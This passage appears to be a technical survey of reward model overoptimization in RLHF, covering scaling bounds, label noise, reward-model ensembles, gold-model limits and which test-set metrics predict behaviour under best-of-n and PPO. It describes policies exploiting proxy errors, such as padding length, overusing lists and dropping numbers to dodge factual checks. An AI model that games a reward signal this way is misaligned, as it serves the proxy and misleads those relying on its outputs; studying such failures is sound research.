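Gao and colleagues could not find a simple rule for how $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues approached the question from theory. Their limit on the gain from $M$ comparisons, given earlier, is part of a joint bound that also covers the KL divergence. If $\sigma$ is again the standard deviation of true quality and $p$ the share of responses relevant to a prompt, a policy with a KL divergence of at most $K$ can gain no more than

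$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The proof treats the two limits separately. For the KL limit, it uses a standard inequality that bounds how far an average can move when a distribution changes by a given KL divergence. Applied to normally distributed quality, the inequality says that for any positive number $t$,

$$\text{gain}\le \frac{K}{t}+\frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

The right side is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, the same gain as a perfectly reliable score gives in the normal model.

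The data limit arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. The dataset contains no information about any other response, so the expected quality of those is just the average. At best, the policy can pick the highest-quality response among the $2pM$ relevant ones, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws is at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(2pM)}$. In effect, a dataset of $M$ comparisons never supports more than perfect best-of-n selection with $n=2pM$.

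Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to the limit. They use the whole budget to compare every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses once, which reveals the complete ranking of those responses. The number of known responses is then about the square root of the number in the upper bound, so its logarithm is half as large. When both budgets are large, the guaranteed gain is therefore within a factor of $\sqrt 2$ of the limit.

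With noisy labels, the upper bound is the same and the construction still works. Each response is compared hundreds or thousands of times, so the share of comparisons it wins is a reliable score even if the individual labels are unreliable. The loss from noise shrinks to zero as $M$ grows.

The practical advice is to let the KL budget $K$ grow like $\log M$. A smaller budget wastes information in the data, while a larger one can't add anything. Since best-of-n has a KL divergence of about $\log n-1$, $n$ can grow in proportion to the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would justify increasing the KL budget by 6.2. This rule doesn't determine the starting budget, because that depends on $p$, which nobody can measure directly.

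Aouad and colleagues' theorem shows only that extra optimization is useless, although they warn that a larger budget risks overoptimization. The proxy in their proof scores each response by its expected quality given the data. This score is already discounted for noise, so optimizing it harder can't lower expected quality. The danger comes from proxies that aren't discounted correctly, which the theorem doesn't cover.

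### Testing the law with a 70B gold model

Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A language model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and the researchers divided each prompt's answers into 300 pairs. They increased $M$ from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts. For each proxy, they then ran best-of-n up to $n=8{,}192$ on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score reached at any $n$.

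These peak scores closely followed a curve of the form $a+b\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99.2% of the variance in the peaks, compared with 80.3% for a curve in $\sqrt M$ and 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. The results were similar for the larger proxies and when the researchers replaced best-of-n with the ideal reinforcement learning solution. They approximated that solution by reweighting the 8,192 answers.

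This is strong evidence that returns to data diminish quickly, but weaker evidence for the square root. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in $\log M$ explained 99.0% of the variance, and a statistical test favoured neither fit. The two are hard to distinguish because $\sqrt{\log M}$ departs from a straight line in $\log M$ by at most about 4% of its range between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the larger proxies without label noise, the tests favoured the square root.

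The experiment also matches the theory less closely than it appears to. In the theory, comparisons provide information only about the responses they include, so a policy could gain nothing on new answers. The experiment tested the proxies on new answers to new prompts, so any gains came from generalization, which the model represents only through the constant $p$. The fits are to the height of the peak, so they don't test the advice about how fast $K$ should grow.

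### Adding noise to the labels

Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment for the two smaller proxies with labels drawn at random from the Bradley–Terry model, which changed 33.6% of the labels. The $\sqrt{\log M}$ curve still explained between 94.7% and 96.3% of the variance in the peaks, so the shape held despite the noise. The noise could still have lowered the peaks, since a good fit doesn't measure their height.

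A rough calculation suggests how large the loss from label noise could be. If a share $\varepsilon$ of labels flips at random, the signal in the data is multiplied by $1-2\varepsilon$, and matching the original precision takes $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many comparisons, or about nine times as many at 33.6%. On a $\sqrt{\log M}$ curve, dividing 300,000 comparisons by nine undoes about a third of the improvement from 600 to 300,000. Bradley–Terry noise mostly affects pairs that are close in quality, so the true loss could differ, but the curve is so flat at this point that even very noisy labels needn't erase most of the improvement.

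Other experiments suggest that label noise can also make the turning point come earlier. Coste and colleagues used a gold model with 7 billion parameters and proxies with 7 million to 1.3 billion. They had difficulty observing overoptimization with noiseless labels, even when they ran best-of-n up to $n=12{,}500$. It became easy to see when they flipped 25% of the labels, about the rate at which human annotators disagree.

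*AlpacaFarm* (2023), which simulated annotators with language models, reports the same contrast between noisy and consistent labels. Training on labels from human crowdworkers, or from 13 simulated annotators with added random flips, first raised and then lowered the win rate. Training on labels from GPT-4 with a single prompt produced no decline. A single label differed from a majority of three in 35% of cases for the humans, 43% for the noisy simulation and 10% for GPT-4. Random flips alone also seemed to cause some overoptimization, though less than flips combined with several annotators. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the noisy labels, because GPT-4 with the same prompt also judged the policies trained on its own labels, so any bias it had would have counted as quality.

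These results do not contradict the normal model, in which independent noise slows the gain but never reverses it, because that model describes noise in the scores, not in the training labels. Wrong labels may occur independently, but once the proxy is trained on them, their effect is a fixed error in the proxy. Such errors can be largest for unusual answers, where few correct labels offset the wrong ones, and optimization makes unusual answers more common. Label noise can therefore raise $\beta$ as well as lower $\alpha$.

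*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) shows one way that random noise becomes a systematic error. Wu flipped up to half of the labels in a dataset of human preferences and trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. The correlation between score and length was 0.16 with the original labels and 0.29 with 30% of them flipped. With half of the labels flipped, the data contained no information about preferences, yet the scores had a rank correlation of 0.39 with length. A network trained on pure noise apparently scores text by its simple features rather than at random.

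Wu then used these models as proxies to pick the best of $n$ answers, for $n$ up to 64, and scored the chosen answers with a reward model trained on the original labels. The gain in that score shrank as noise increased and reached zero when half of the labels were wrong. Every proxy's own score still rose with $n$, because the highest score in a larger sample is higher on average.

Label noise also halves the reward gap between two answers while hardly changing accuracy, which is less alarming than Wu suggests. The smaller model's gap halved when 16% of labels were wrong, and the larger model's when 33% were. In the Bradley–Terry model, flipping a quarter of the labels should halve small gaps without changing which answer scores higher, so it affects reinforcement learning but not best-of-n.

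The effect of wrong labels depends on which labels are wrong as well as how many. When Wu flipped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the largest reward gaps, the smaller model disagreed with the original one on 23% of test pairs. When the 30% with the smallest gaps were flipped instead, it disagreed on 40%, compared with 20% when the flips were random. Annotators make most of their mistakes on close calls, but no real group of annotators gets every close call wrong, so the 40% figure exaggerates the damage.

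Larger reward models can tolerate a lot of random noise in their labels. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), an 8B model trained with half of its labels replaced at random still scored 0.757 on RewardBench, a test of how well reward models rank answers, compared with 0.532 when all the labels were random. Nobody optimized a policy against that model, so the result doesn't show how much optimization it would take before the true reward started to fall.

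### Averaging several reward models

If different reward models make different errors, combining them should help. Such a group is called an ensemble. Suppose that the members' errors have a shared part with variance $\sigma_s^2$ and an individual part with variance $\sigma_u^2$. The error variance of the average of $k$ members is

$$\sigma_s^2+\frac{\sigma_u^2}{k}$$

If true quality has a variance of 1 and each part of the error has a variance of 0.5, a single model's squared correlation with true quality is 0.50. Averaging five models raises it to 0.63, but averaging more can't raise it above 0.67.

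Coste and colleagues tested three ways of combining five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. The first takes the average score. The second takes the lowest of the five scores, so an answer does well only if every member approves of it. The third subtracts a penalty proportional to the variance between the members' scores. With noiseless labels, all three raised the final gold score under best-of-n by about 30% over a single model. With 25% of labels flipped, the improvement was up to about 75%. Part of this came from avoiding a decline, since the single models had already overoptimized by $n=12{,}500$. (In direct comparisons with noisy labels, the gold model preferred the ensembles' answers about 58% of the time, which sounds less impressive.)

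When the labels were noisy, optimizing the average score still led to overoptimization, but using the lowest score or a variance penalty did not. All five members were trained on the same wrong labels, so averaging couldn't be expected to remove the errors that those labels caused in every member. The members often score unfamiliar answers differently, and both the lowest score and the variance penalty reduce the reward for these answers. During reinforcement learning on the average score, the variance between members rose about 2.5-fold, which suggests that the policy was moving towards answers that only some members overrated. With the penalty, the variance rose by about 20%.

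In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods reduced overoptimization but needed a small KL penalty to prevent it completely. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which also prevented much of the improvement.

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion with human preference labels. They compared pretraining ensembles, whose members came from different pretraining runs, with fine-tuning ensembles, whose members shared one pretrained model and differed only in fine-tuning. In summarization with their largest proxy reward models, best-of-n summaries beat the base policy's summaries 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with a fine-tuning ensemble and 90% with a pretraining ensemble. In reinforcement learning, the evaluation score sometimes fell as the proxy score rose. This happened most with single models and least with pretraining ensembles.

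The cautious methods had no clear advantage here, and plain averaging was usually the best or close to it. Taking the lowest score also has a technical problem. The overall level of a Bradley–Terry model's scores is arbitrary for each prompt, so one model in the ensemble may score every answer lower than the others do, and the minimum is then always that model's score. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a term to the training objective that keeps the scores in each pair centred near zero.

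Some errors survived every method. All the ensemble members shared them, so a penalty for disagreement could not correct them. In the chatbot data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length, though annotators had favoured longer ones only slightly. When the training goal was factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid factual errors.

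Training several full reward models takes a lot of compute, and an ensemble that needs less may work about as well. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), a single 1.3B model with three separate output layers reached about the same gold score under reinforcement learning as three separately fine-tuned models. This may be because separate fine-tuning adds little variety when every member starts from the same pretrained model, which would fit the results of Eisenstein and colleagues.

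### The gold model is also a proxy

The simulation measures how far the proxy departs from the gold model, but the gold model also makes errors. An example from Gao and colleagues inadvertently shows this. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 returned the correct answer, "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. Best-of-100 returned an answer about a tornado, which scored −0.34. Best-of-30,000 returned a description of potholes, which scored 0.55, so the experiment counts it as better than the correct answer.

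Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. If optimization exploits an error that the proxy learned from the gold model, both scores rise and the answers appear to improve. The measured turning point can then come later than the real one, or not appear at all. It can also come too early, because the gold model may underrate unusual answers that people would like.

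Newer versions of the experiment have the same limitation. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained a 32B gold model on pairs of Reddit stories, using votes as labels. It agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs. They trained smaller models from the same family on its judgments, then used them as judges to train a language model to write stories. With one 4B judge, the gold model's rating of the policy peaked at 803 Elo points and fell to 501 by the end of the run. This drop looks like overoptimization, but the 79% agreement was measured on stories written by people and may not hold for stories from a policy optimized against a related model. The paper describes the gold model as a learned reference, not a measure of human judgment. A small follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive.

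Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether a related evaluator is too lenient. Their main evaluator was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data as the proxies. They also used PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen that data. With PaLM 2 as the evaluator, they found more cases in which stronger optimization made answers worse. Wu's evaluator is even more closely related to the proxies, since it differs from them only in how many labels were flipped.

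Simulated noise is also easier to deal with than human error. Gao and colleagues used no noise, and the others flipped labels independently or drew them independently from the Bradley–Terry model. Independent errors matter less as the data grows, so the theory of Aouad and colleagues can treat them as a temporary problem. More data doesn't reduce a bias that annotators share, and every member of an ensemble learns that bias, as does a gold model trained on human labels.

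In the crowdworker experiment in *AlpacaFarm*, people rather than a simulated judge labelled the training data and evaluated the results. The eventual fall in the win rate is therefore good evidence that overoptimization isn't an artefact of gold models. The earlier rise is harder to interpret, because the crowdworkers tended to prefer longer answers and best-of-16 selection increased the average length from 278 characters to 570. Some of the measured improvement may have been due to length.

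## Whether agreement on a test set predicts behaviour under optimization

The most direct way to learn how a proxy behaves under optimization is to optimize against it and measure true quality along the way, but this takes a lot of computation. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) needed more than 500,000 inferences to do it for a single reward model, even on maths problems with known answers. Developers usually rely instead on a figure calculated in advance from a labelled test set, such as accuracy or correlation with the labels. In the normal model, either figure determines the gain at every $n$. With real proxies, the usefulness of such a figure depends on which answers the test set compares.

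### Differences between prompts inflate the correlation

Landesberg studied best-of-4 selection on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Each prompt had four answers, all from reasonably good Llama models, and an AI judge scored every answer from 0 to 100. The judge's scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47, which many developers would consider acceptable. But picking the answer the judge scored highest achieved only 21.0% of the improvement over a random pick that a perfect judge would have achieved. That answer was the best of the four 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random pick.

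The within-prompt correlation was only 0.27. A made-up example with two prompts shows how the two correlations can differ:

| | True quality | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Easy prompt, answer 1 | 8 | 9 |
| Easy prompt, answer 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Hard prompt, answer 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Hard prompt, answer 2 | 3 | 2 |

The correlation over all four answers is 0.95, because the answers to the easy prompt are better than the answers to the hard one and the judge scores them higher. Within each prompt the correlation is −1, so best-of-2 picks the worse answer both times. Best-of-n only compares answers to the same prompt, so it gains nothing from the judge's ability to separate easy prompts from hard ones.

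In Landesberg's data, 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels lay between prompts. The within-prompt part of the overall correlation is therefore about $\sqrt{0.26\times 0.19}\times 0.27$, or 0.06. If the judge had been unable to distinguish between answers to the same prompt, the overall correlation would still have been about 0.41.

In the normal model, the judge's share of the possible gain equals the within-prompt correlation, which is 27% here. The observed share was 21%, much closer to 27% than to 47%.

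Landesberg also ran five other judges on 500 of the prompts:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The within-prompt correlation is within 6 percentage points of the achieved share for every judge, while the overall correlation is 11 to 23 points too high. However, the overall correlation ranks the five judges correctly, and the within-prompt correlation swaps two of them. A developer who only wants to choose between judges could have used either figure here, but predicting how much selection will gain requires the within-prompt correlation.

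Overall correlation can also improve without any change in the judge's choices. When Landesberg recalibrated the scores with a function that never reverses their order, the overall correlation rose by about 23% on average, while the share of the possible gain fell by 0.3 percentage points.

Landesberg names GPT-5 as the main judge, but there is some doubt about this. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) describes what appears to be the same dataset and reports that its reference labels are scores from that same version of GPT-5. The cheap judge in that paper was GPT-4.1-nano, run at a temperature of 0 (the setting that minimizes randomness). The paper reports that GPT-5 didn't offer this setting, yet Landesberg's main judge supposedly used it. So either the 0.47 compares GPT-5 with itself, or the stored judge scores came from GPT-4.1-nano. The second seems likelier, since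 GPT-5 achieved 79.8% of the possible gain in a separate test on 40 prompts. In either case, the results show agreement with GPT-5 and not with people.

### Ties and direct comparisons

The judge gave the same score to both answers in 66.5% of within-prompt pairs. It used only about 20 different scores, and 99% of a sample of 500 prompts had a tie for first place. Best-of-n must then pick at random among the tied answers.

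How much ties reduce the gain from picking the highest-scoring answer depends on where they occur. Suppose a judge gives only two scores, and 79% of answers get the higher one. Two random answers tie 67% of the time, and the best score among four answers is on average 0.51 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.03 for a normal distribution without ties. If only 21% of answers get the higher score, the tie rate is the same but the difference is 0.98. For a given correlation with quality, the gain is proportional to this difference, so ties among the low scores hardly matter, while ties among the top scores, which occur when a judge calls most answers excellent, roughly halve the gain.

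The number of distinct score levels matters less. In a simulation by Landesberg, rounding continuous scores to 20 levels reduced the share of the possible gain achieved from 57.6% to 54.9%, and rounding to five levels reduced it to 40.8%.

Asking the judge to compare two answers directly is an obvious way to avoid ties. Landesberg tried this on 7,000 pairs. The tie rate fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and the share of the possible best-of-2 gain rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. Where the separate scores had tied but the labels differed, the direct comparison was right about 78% of the time. (The pairs included 500 easy ones with a deliberately bad answer, which raised the overall figures.)

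The improvement seems to be strong evidence that the judge could detect differences that its scores didn't reflect, but some of it was due to a better judge if the stored scores came from GPT-4.1-nano and the comparisons from GPT-5. Direct comparison did worse in two smaller tests in which the same judge scored four answers separately and then compared all six pairs. The share of the possible gain achieved fell from 26.2% to 12.3% for GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, and from 79.8% to 68.6% for GPT-5 on 40 prompts. The samples are small, but these results are a reason to test direct comparison on the actual selection task before relying on it.

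### Equal accuracy, different outcomes

Landesberg gave the judges only four candidates per prompt, too few to reveal a turning point. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested stronger optimization in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, each on preference data with a different share of its labels flipped. Each reward model served as the gold model with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they measured the proxy's accuracy on RewardBench prompts. They also measured how much optimizing against the proxy raised the gold score, as a share of the gain from optimizing against the gold model directly.

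The rank correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75 under best-of-n and 0.61 under PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, which Wen and colleagues ran without a KL penalty. They call the relationship weak, which seems harsh for 0.75. However, the ten models differed mainly in the amount of random label noise, which affects both accuracy and optimization. Reward models that differ in their biases could easily show a weaker relationship.

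Proxies of similar accuracy still behaved differently. Gold scores hardly fell under best-of-n, however large $n$ became, when the gold model was trained on unflipped labels, but they eventually fell for nearly every proxy when it was trained with 15% of labels flipped. Wen and colleagues also calculated numerically how accuracy should relate to the gain if all errors were independent and normal, although Baker's arcsine formula gives this relationship exactly. Several of the real combinations lay far from the predicted curve.

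Accuracy can't determine where quality starts to fall, because agreement between two models is symmetric and overoptimization isn't. If model A ranks 80% of pairs the same way as model B, then B ranks 80% the same way as A. But suppose A greatly overrates a few strange answers that B scores very low, and B has no similar errors. Selecting hard on A's scores then gives answers that B scores low, while selecting hard on B's scores may give answers that A scores high.

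Wen and colleagues found that using more answers per prompt can make the test more informative. With five answers per prompt instead of two, the rank correlation with the outcome rose from 0.64 to between 0.65 and 0.68 for most measures under best-of-n, and from 0.64 to between 0.66 and 0.69 under PPO. More answers per prompt generally helped even when the total number of answers stayed the same. Ten answers allow five comparisons when arranged as five pairs, but twenty when arranged as two sets of five. This advantage shrank as the test set grew. When the researchers held the number of noisy human comparisons constant, extra answers per prompt still helped predict best-of-n results but made little difference for PPO.

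These improvements are modest, and the choice of answers can matter more than their number. The original RewardBench pairs, with two answers per prompt, predicted best-of-n (0.75) better than any of the five-answer measures did, though they predicted PPO (0.61) worse.

### Test sets that track overoptimization

Kim and colleagues examined the choice of answers in more detail. They used 14 publicly available reward models for maths, where an answer key can stand in for true quality. For each reward model, they ran best-of-n up to $n=1{,}024$ and fitted the curve $d(\alpha-\beta d)$ from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* to both the true score and the proxy score. Their "degree of overoptimization" is the area between the two curves, relative to the area under the true one:

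$$\gamma = \frac{\int |f(d)-g(d)|\,dd}{\int f(d)\,dd}$$

Here $f$ is the gain in true score, $g$ is the gain in proxy score, and $d$ is again the square root of the KL divergence.

They then built 16 kinds of test set and asked how well reward models' scores on each one predicted $\gamma$. The table gives the share of the variance in $\gamma$ that five of these designs explained, for two policies (a specialized maths model and a general Llama model):

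| Test design | Maths policy | Llama policy |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written solution against one wrong answer from a raw version of GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| AI-written solution against one wrong answer from a random model | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| AI-written solution must beat nine wrong answers | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Three correct answers must all beat three wrong ones | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Average over all nine pairs from the same six answers | 0.89 | 0.71 |

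The first design, which RewardBench uses for maths, was almost useless. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens (word fragments), while the wrong answers tended to be much longer, so a reward model could often pick the right answer by its length. Rewriting the human solutions with GPT-4o removed much of this difference. Variety among the wrong answers also mattered. With three restyled versions of one wrong answer, the test explained 21% of the variance for the maths policy, compared with 92% when the three wrong answers came from different models.

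But $\gamma$ measures more than overoptimization. In the normal model, the true gain is $\rho$ times the proxy gain. The value of $\gamma$ depends on how the scores are scaled, and if both are in the same units, it equals $1/\rho-1$. At a reliability of 0.5, $\gamma$ is therefore 1 even though true quality never falls. A test that predicts $\gamma$ well might be predicting how much true quality rises per unit of proxy gain, rather than the point where true quality starts to fall.

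Kim and colleagues also examined how well the test designs predicted the results of actual optimization. Designs that predicted $\gamma$ better generally predicted PPO performance better too, but only up to a point. One design explained close to 90% of the variance in $\gamma$ but only 74% of the variance in PPO results, while the best design for predicting PPO results explained over 83% of their variance. They see this as an instance of Goodhart's law and recommend using $\gamma$ to check a benchmark rather than as a design target.

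Their more specific explanation is that the two optimization methods use different information. A test that requires correct answers to outscore every wrong one resembles best-of-n, where a single overrated answer can win. PPO learns from the scores of many ordinary answers, so the average over all pairs represents it better. The difference could also be chance, since with 14 reward models a 95% interval around 74% runs from roughly 37% to 91%.

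The results partly carried over to other tasks. With nine reward models and best-of-16 sampling, the design with three correct and three wrong answers predicted code generation performance better than the benchmarks RewardBench and RM-Bench did. For safety, its rank correlation with the outcome was above 0.6, but the linear relationship wasn't statistically significant.

### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

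Accuracy can also fail to predict how quickly a policy improves. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a policy can improve arbitrarily slowly even when the reward model used to train it ranks every pair of answers correctly.

The reason is easiest to see in a policy that has a separate adjustable weight for each answer. If $\pi(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$, $r(y)$ its reward and $\bar r$ the average reward under the current policy, reinforcement learning changes that answer's weight at a rate of

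$$\pi(y)\,\bigl(r(y)-\bar r\bigr)$$

Suppose a policy gives two answers with equal probability. If their rewards are 0 and 1, the better answer's weight grows at a rate of 0.25. If the rewards are 0.50 and 0.51, the ranking is the same but the rate is 0.0025. Learning is slow whenever the policy's likely answers all receive nearly the same reward, even if the reward model separates unlikely answers well.

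For real language models, Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance of the rewards to the power of −1/3. Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long. Multiplying every reward by a constant can also increase the variance, so the researchers put all their reward models on a common scale before comparing them.

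In their main experiment, they used a gold model as the true reward, trained five ordinary proxies, and constructed a sixth that kept the true ranking but squeezed the scores together. They then trained a separate copy of a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on each proxy. The sixth proxy was perfectly accurate but raised the true reward more slowly than less accurate ones did. In the first couple of passes over the data, one of the ordinary proxies worked better than training on the true reward itself.

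Across all the reward signals, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one pass. Accuracy on the policy's own answers correlated at −0.28 with that gain, but the correlation is negative because a perfectly accurate reward signal that trains the policy slowly was deliberately included. A simple average of variance and accuracy correlated at 0.94.

Errors also add to the variance of a reward model's scores, so high variance alone doesn't make a reward model good. In a test of four public reward models on several policies, the one with the highest variance for every policy raised its own score the most, but it was inaccurate and the true reward didn't rise to match. Policies trained with accurate reward models also tended to reach a given true reward at a lower KL divergence, while in longer training the gains from ordinary proxies levelled off sooner and could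 reverse. This is compatible with the normal model, in which reliability determines the gain per unit of KL divergence but not the number of training steps needed to reach that divergence. Squeezing the scores into a narrower range doesn't affect best-of-n.

Because the variance depends on the policy, no single ranking of reward models can be right for every policy. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports results for eight strong reward models matched to the policy being trained. Their benchmark scores ranged from 55.5 to 68.5, but the policies trained on them with PPO all scored between 59.5 and 60.7, and the reward model with the lowest benchmark score produced the best policy. The differences between the policies could be noise, but the results suggest that once reward models are reasonably good, a few extra benchmark points do little to predict the result of training.

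It is less clear whether the test answers should come from the policy itself. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with high accuracy on other models' answers but low accuracy on the policy's own trained the policy poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. Wen and colleagues found that using only the policy's own answers did not consistently improve predictions of behaviour under optimization.

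### What to measure before optimizing

Within-prompt correlation has the best support as a predictor of how much selection gains. For all five judges in Landesberg's table, it was close to the share of the possible gain that selection achieved, but both figures came from the same answers, so the correlation wasn't tested as a forecast. Wen and colleagues compared correlations over five answers per prompt with the results of separate optimization runs, and found rank correlations of 0.66 to 0.69 between the two. Neither study shows that within-prompt correlation predicts the turning point. The measure can also fail as a predictor when samples are small or ties are common. In a pilot by Landesberg with four fresh answers from one model to each of 24 prompts, within-prompt correlation was 0.29, but selection achieved only 2.2% of the possible gain.

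The tie rate is easy to report because it requires no labels, but none of these studies tested it separately as a predictor. Landesberg's simulation shows that coarser scores reduce the gain, but the effect depends on where the ties fall. The share of prompts with a tie for first place is therefore more useful than the share of tied pairs.

Optimization favours the answers that a reward model scores highest, so agreement on those answers is the most relevant. *Establishing Reliability Metrics for Reward Models in Large Language Models* (April 2025) proposes RETA ("reliable at $\eta$"), the average true quality of the answers that a reward model scores in its top fraction $\eta$. Unlike a reliability coefficient, RETA would be low for a reward model that consistently favoured bad answers.

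RETA is closely related to best-of-n. Given the runner-up's rank, the winner is equally likely to be any answer ranked above it. The winner's expected quality is therefore RETA evaluated at the share of answers above the runner-up. This share averages $2/(n+1)$, or about 3% for $n=64$. Measuring RETA at 3% is close to measuring the result of best-of-64 directly, so the metric needs little separate validation for that use.

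Testing on high-scoring answers also makes good use of labels. A developer can generate and score 7,000 answers cheaply, then label 200 from the top 3%. In the earlier example of rare bad outputs, those 200 answers would almost certainly include several bad ones, whereas a random sample of 200 would have only an 18% chance of including any.

Evidence is mixed on whether top-score measures predict better than ordinary accuracy. In tests by Gui and colleagues, these measures were only slightly better at identifying where limiting $n$ would help. Wen and colleagues varied the ranks of the test answers and found that agreement on high-quality answers was more informative for PPO, while agreement on middling answers was more informative for best-of-n. But they ranked answers by gold score. An answer that the proxy greatly overrates has a low gold score, so a test restricted to high gold scores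 would leave out the answers that cause overoptimization.

Even the average quality of the top answers can hide a specific failure. *CriticHack* (2026) describes a reward model for robots that distinguished success from failure well overall but was poor at detecting when the robot had handled the wrong object. Optimizing against it could increase both the success rate and the number of wrong-object failures. A developer who suspects such a failure has to count it separately.

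Reinforcement learning can also produce answers that were too rare in the base policy to appear in any advance test. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) therefore compares the whole distributions of proxy and gold scores every 300 training steps, since an average would understate how much differences at the high end affect training. Without a gold model, developers can label a small sample from each new policy. Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 labels to check whether a judge calibrated on the old policy is still right on average. Three ordinary policies passed their check, and a deliberately unhelpful one failed because the calibrated judge overrated its answers by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. They didn't optimize any of these policies against the judge, so it is still unknown whether the check would give warning before true quality falls.
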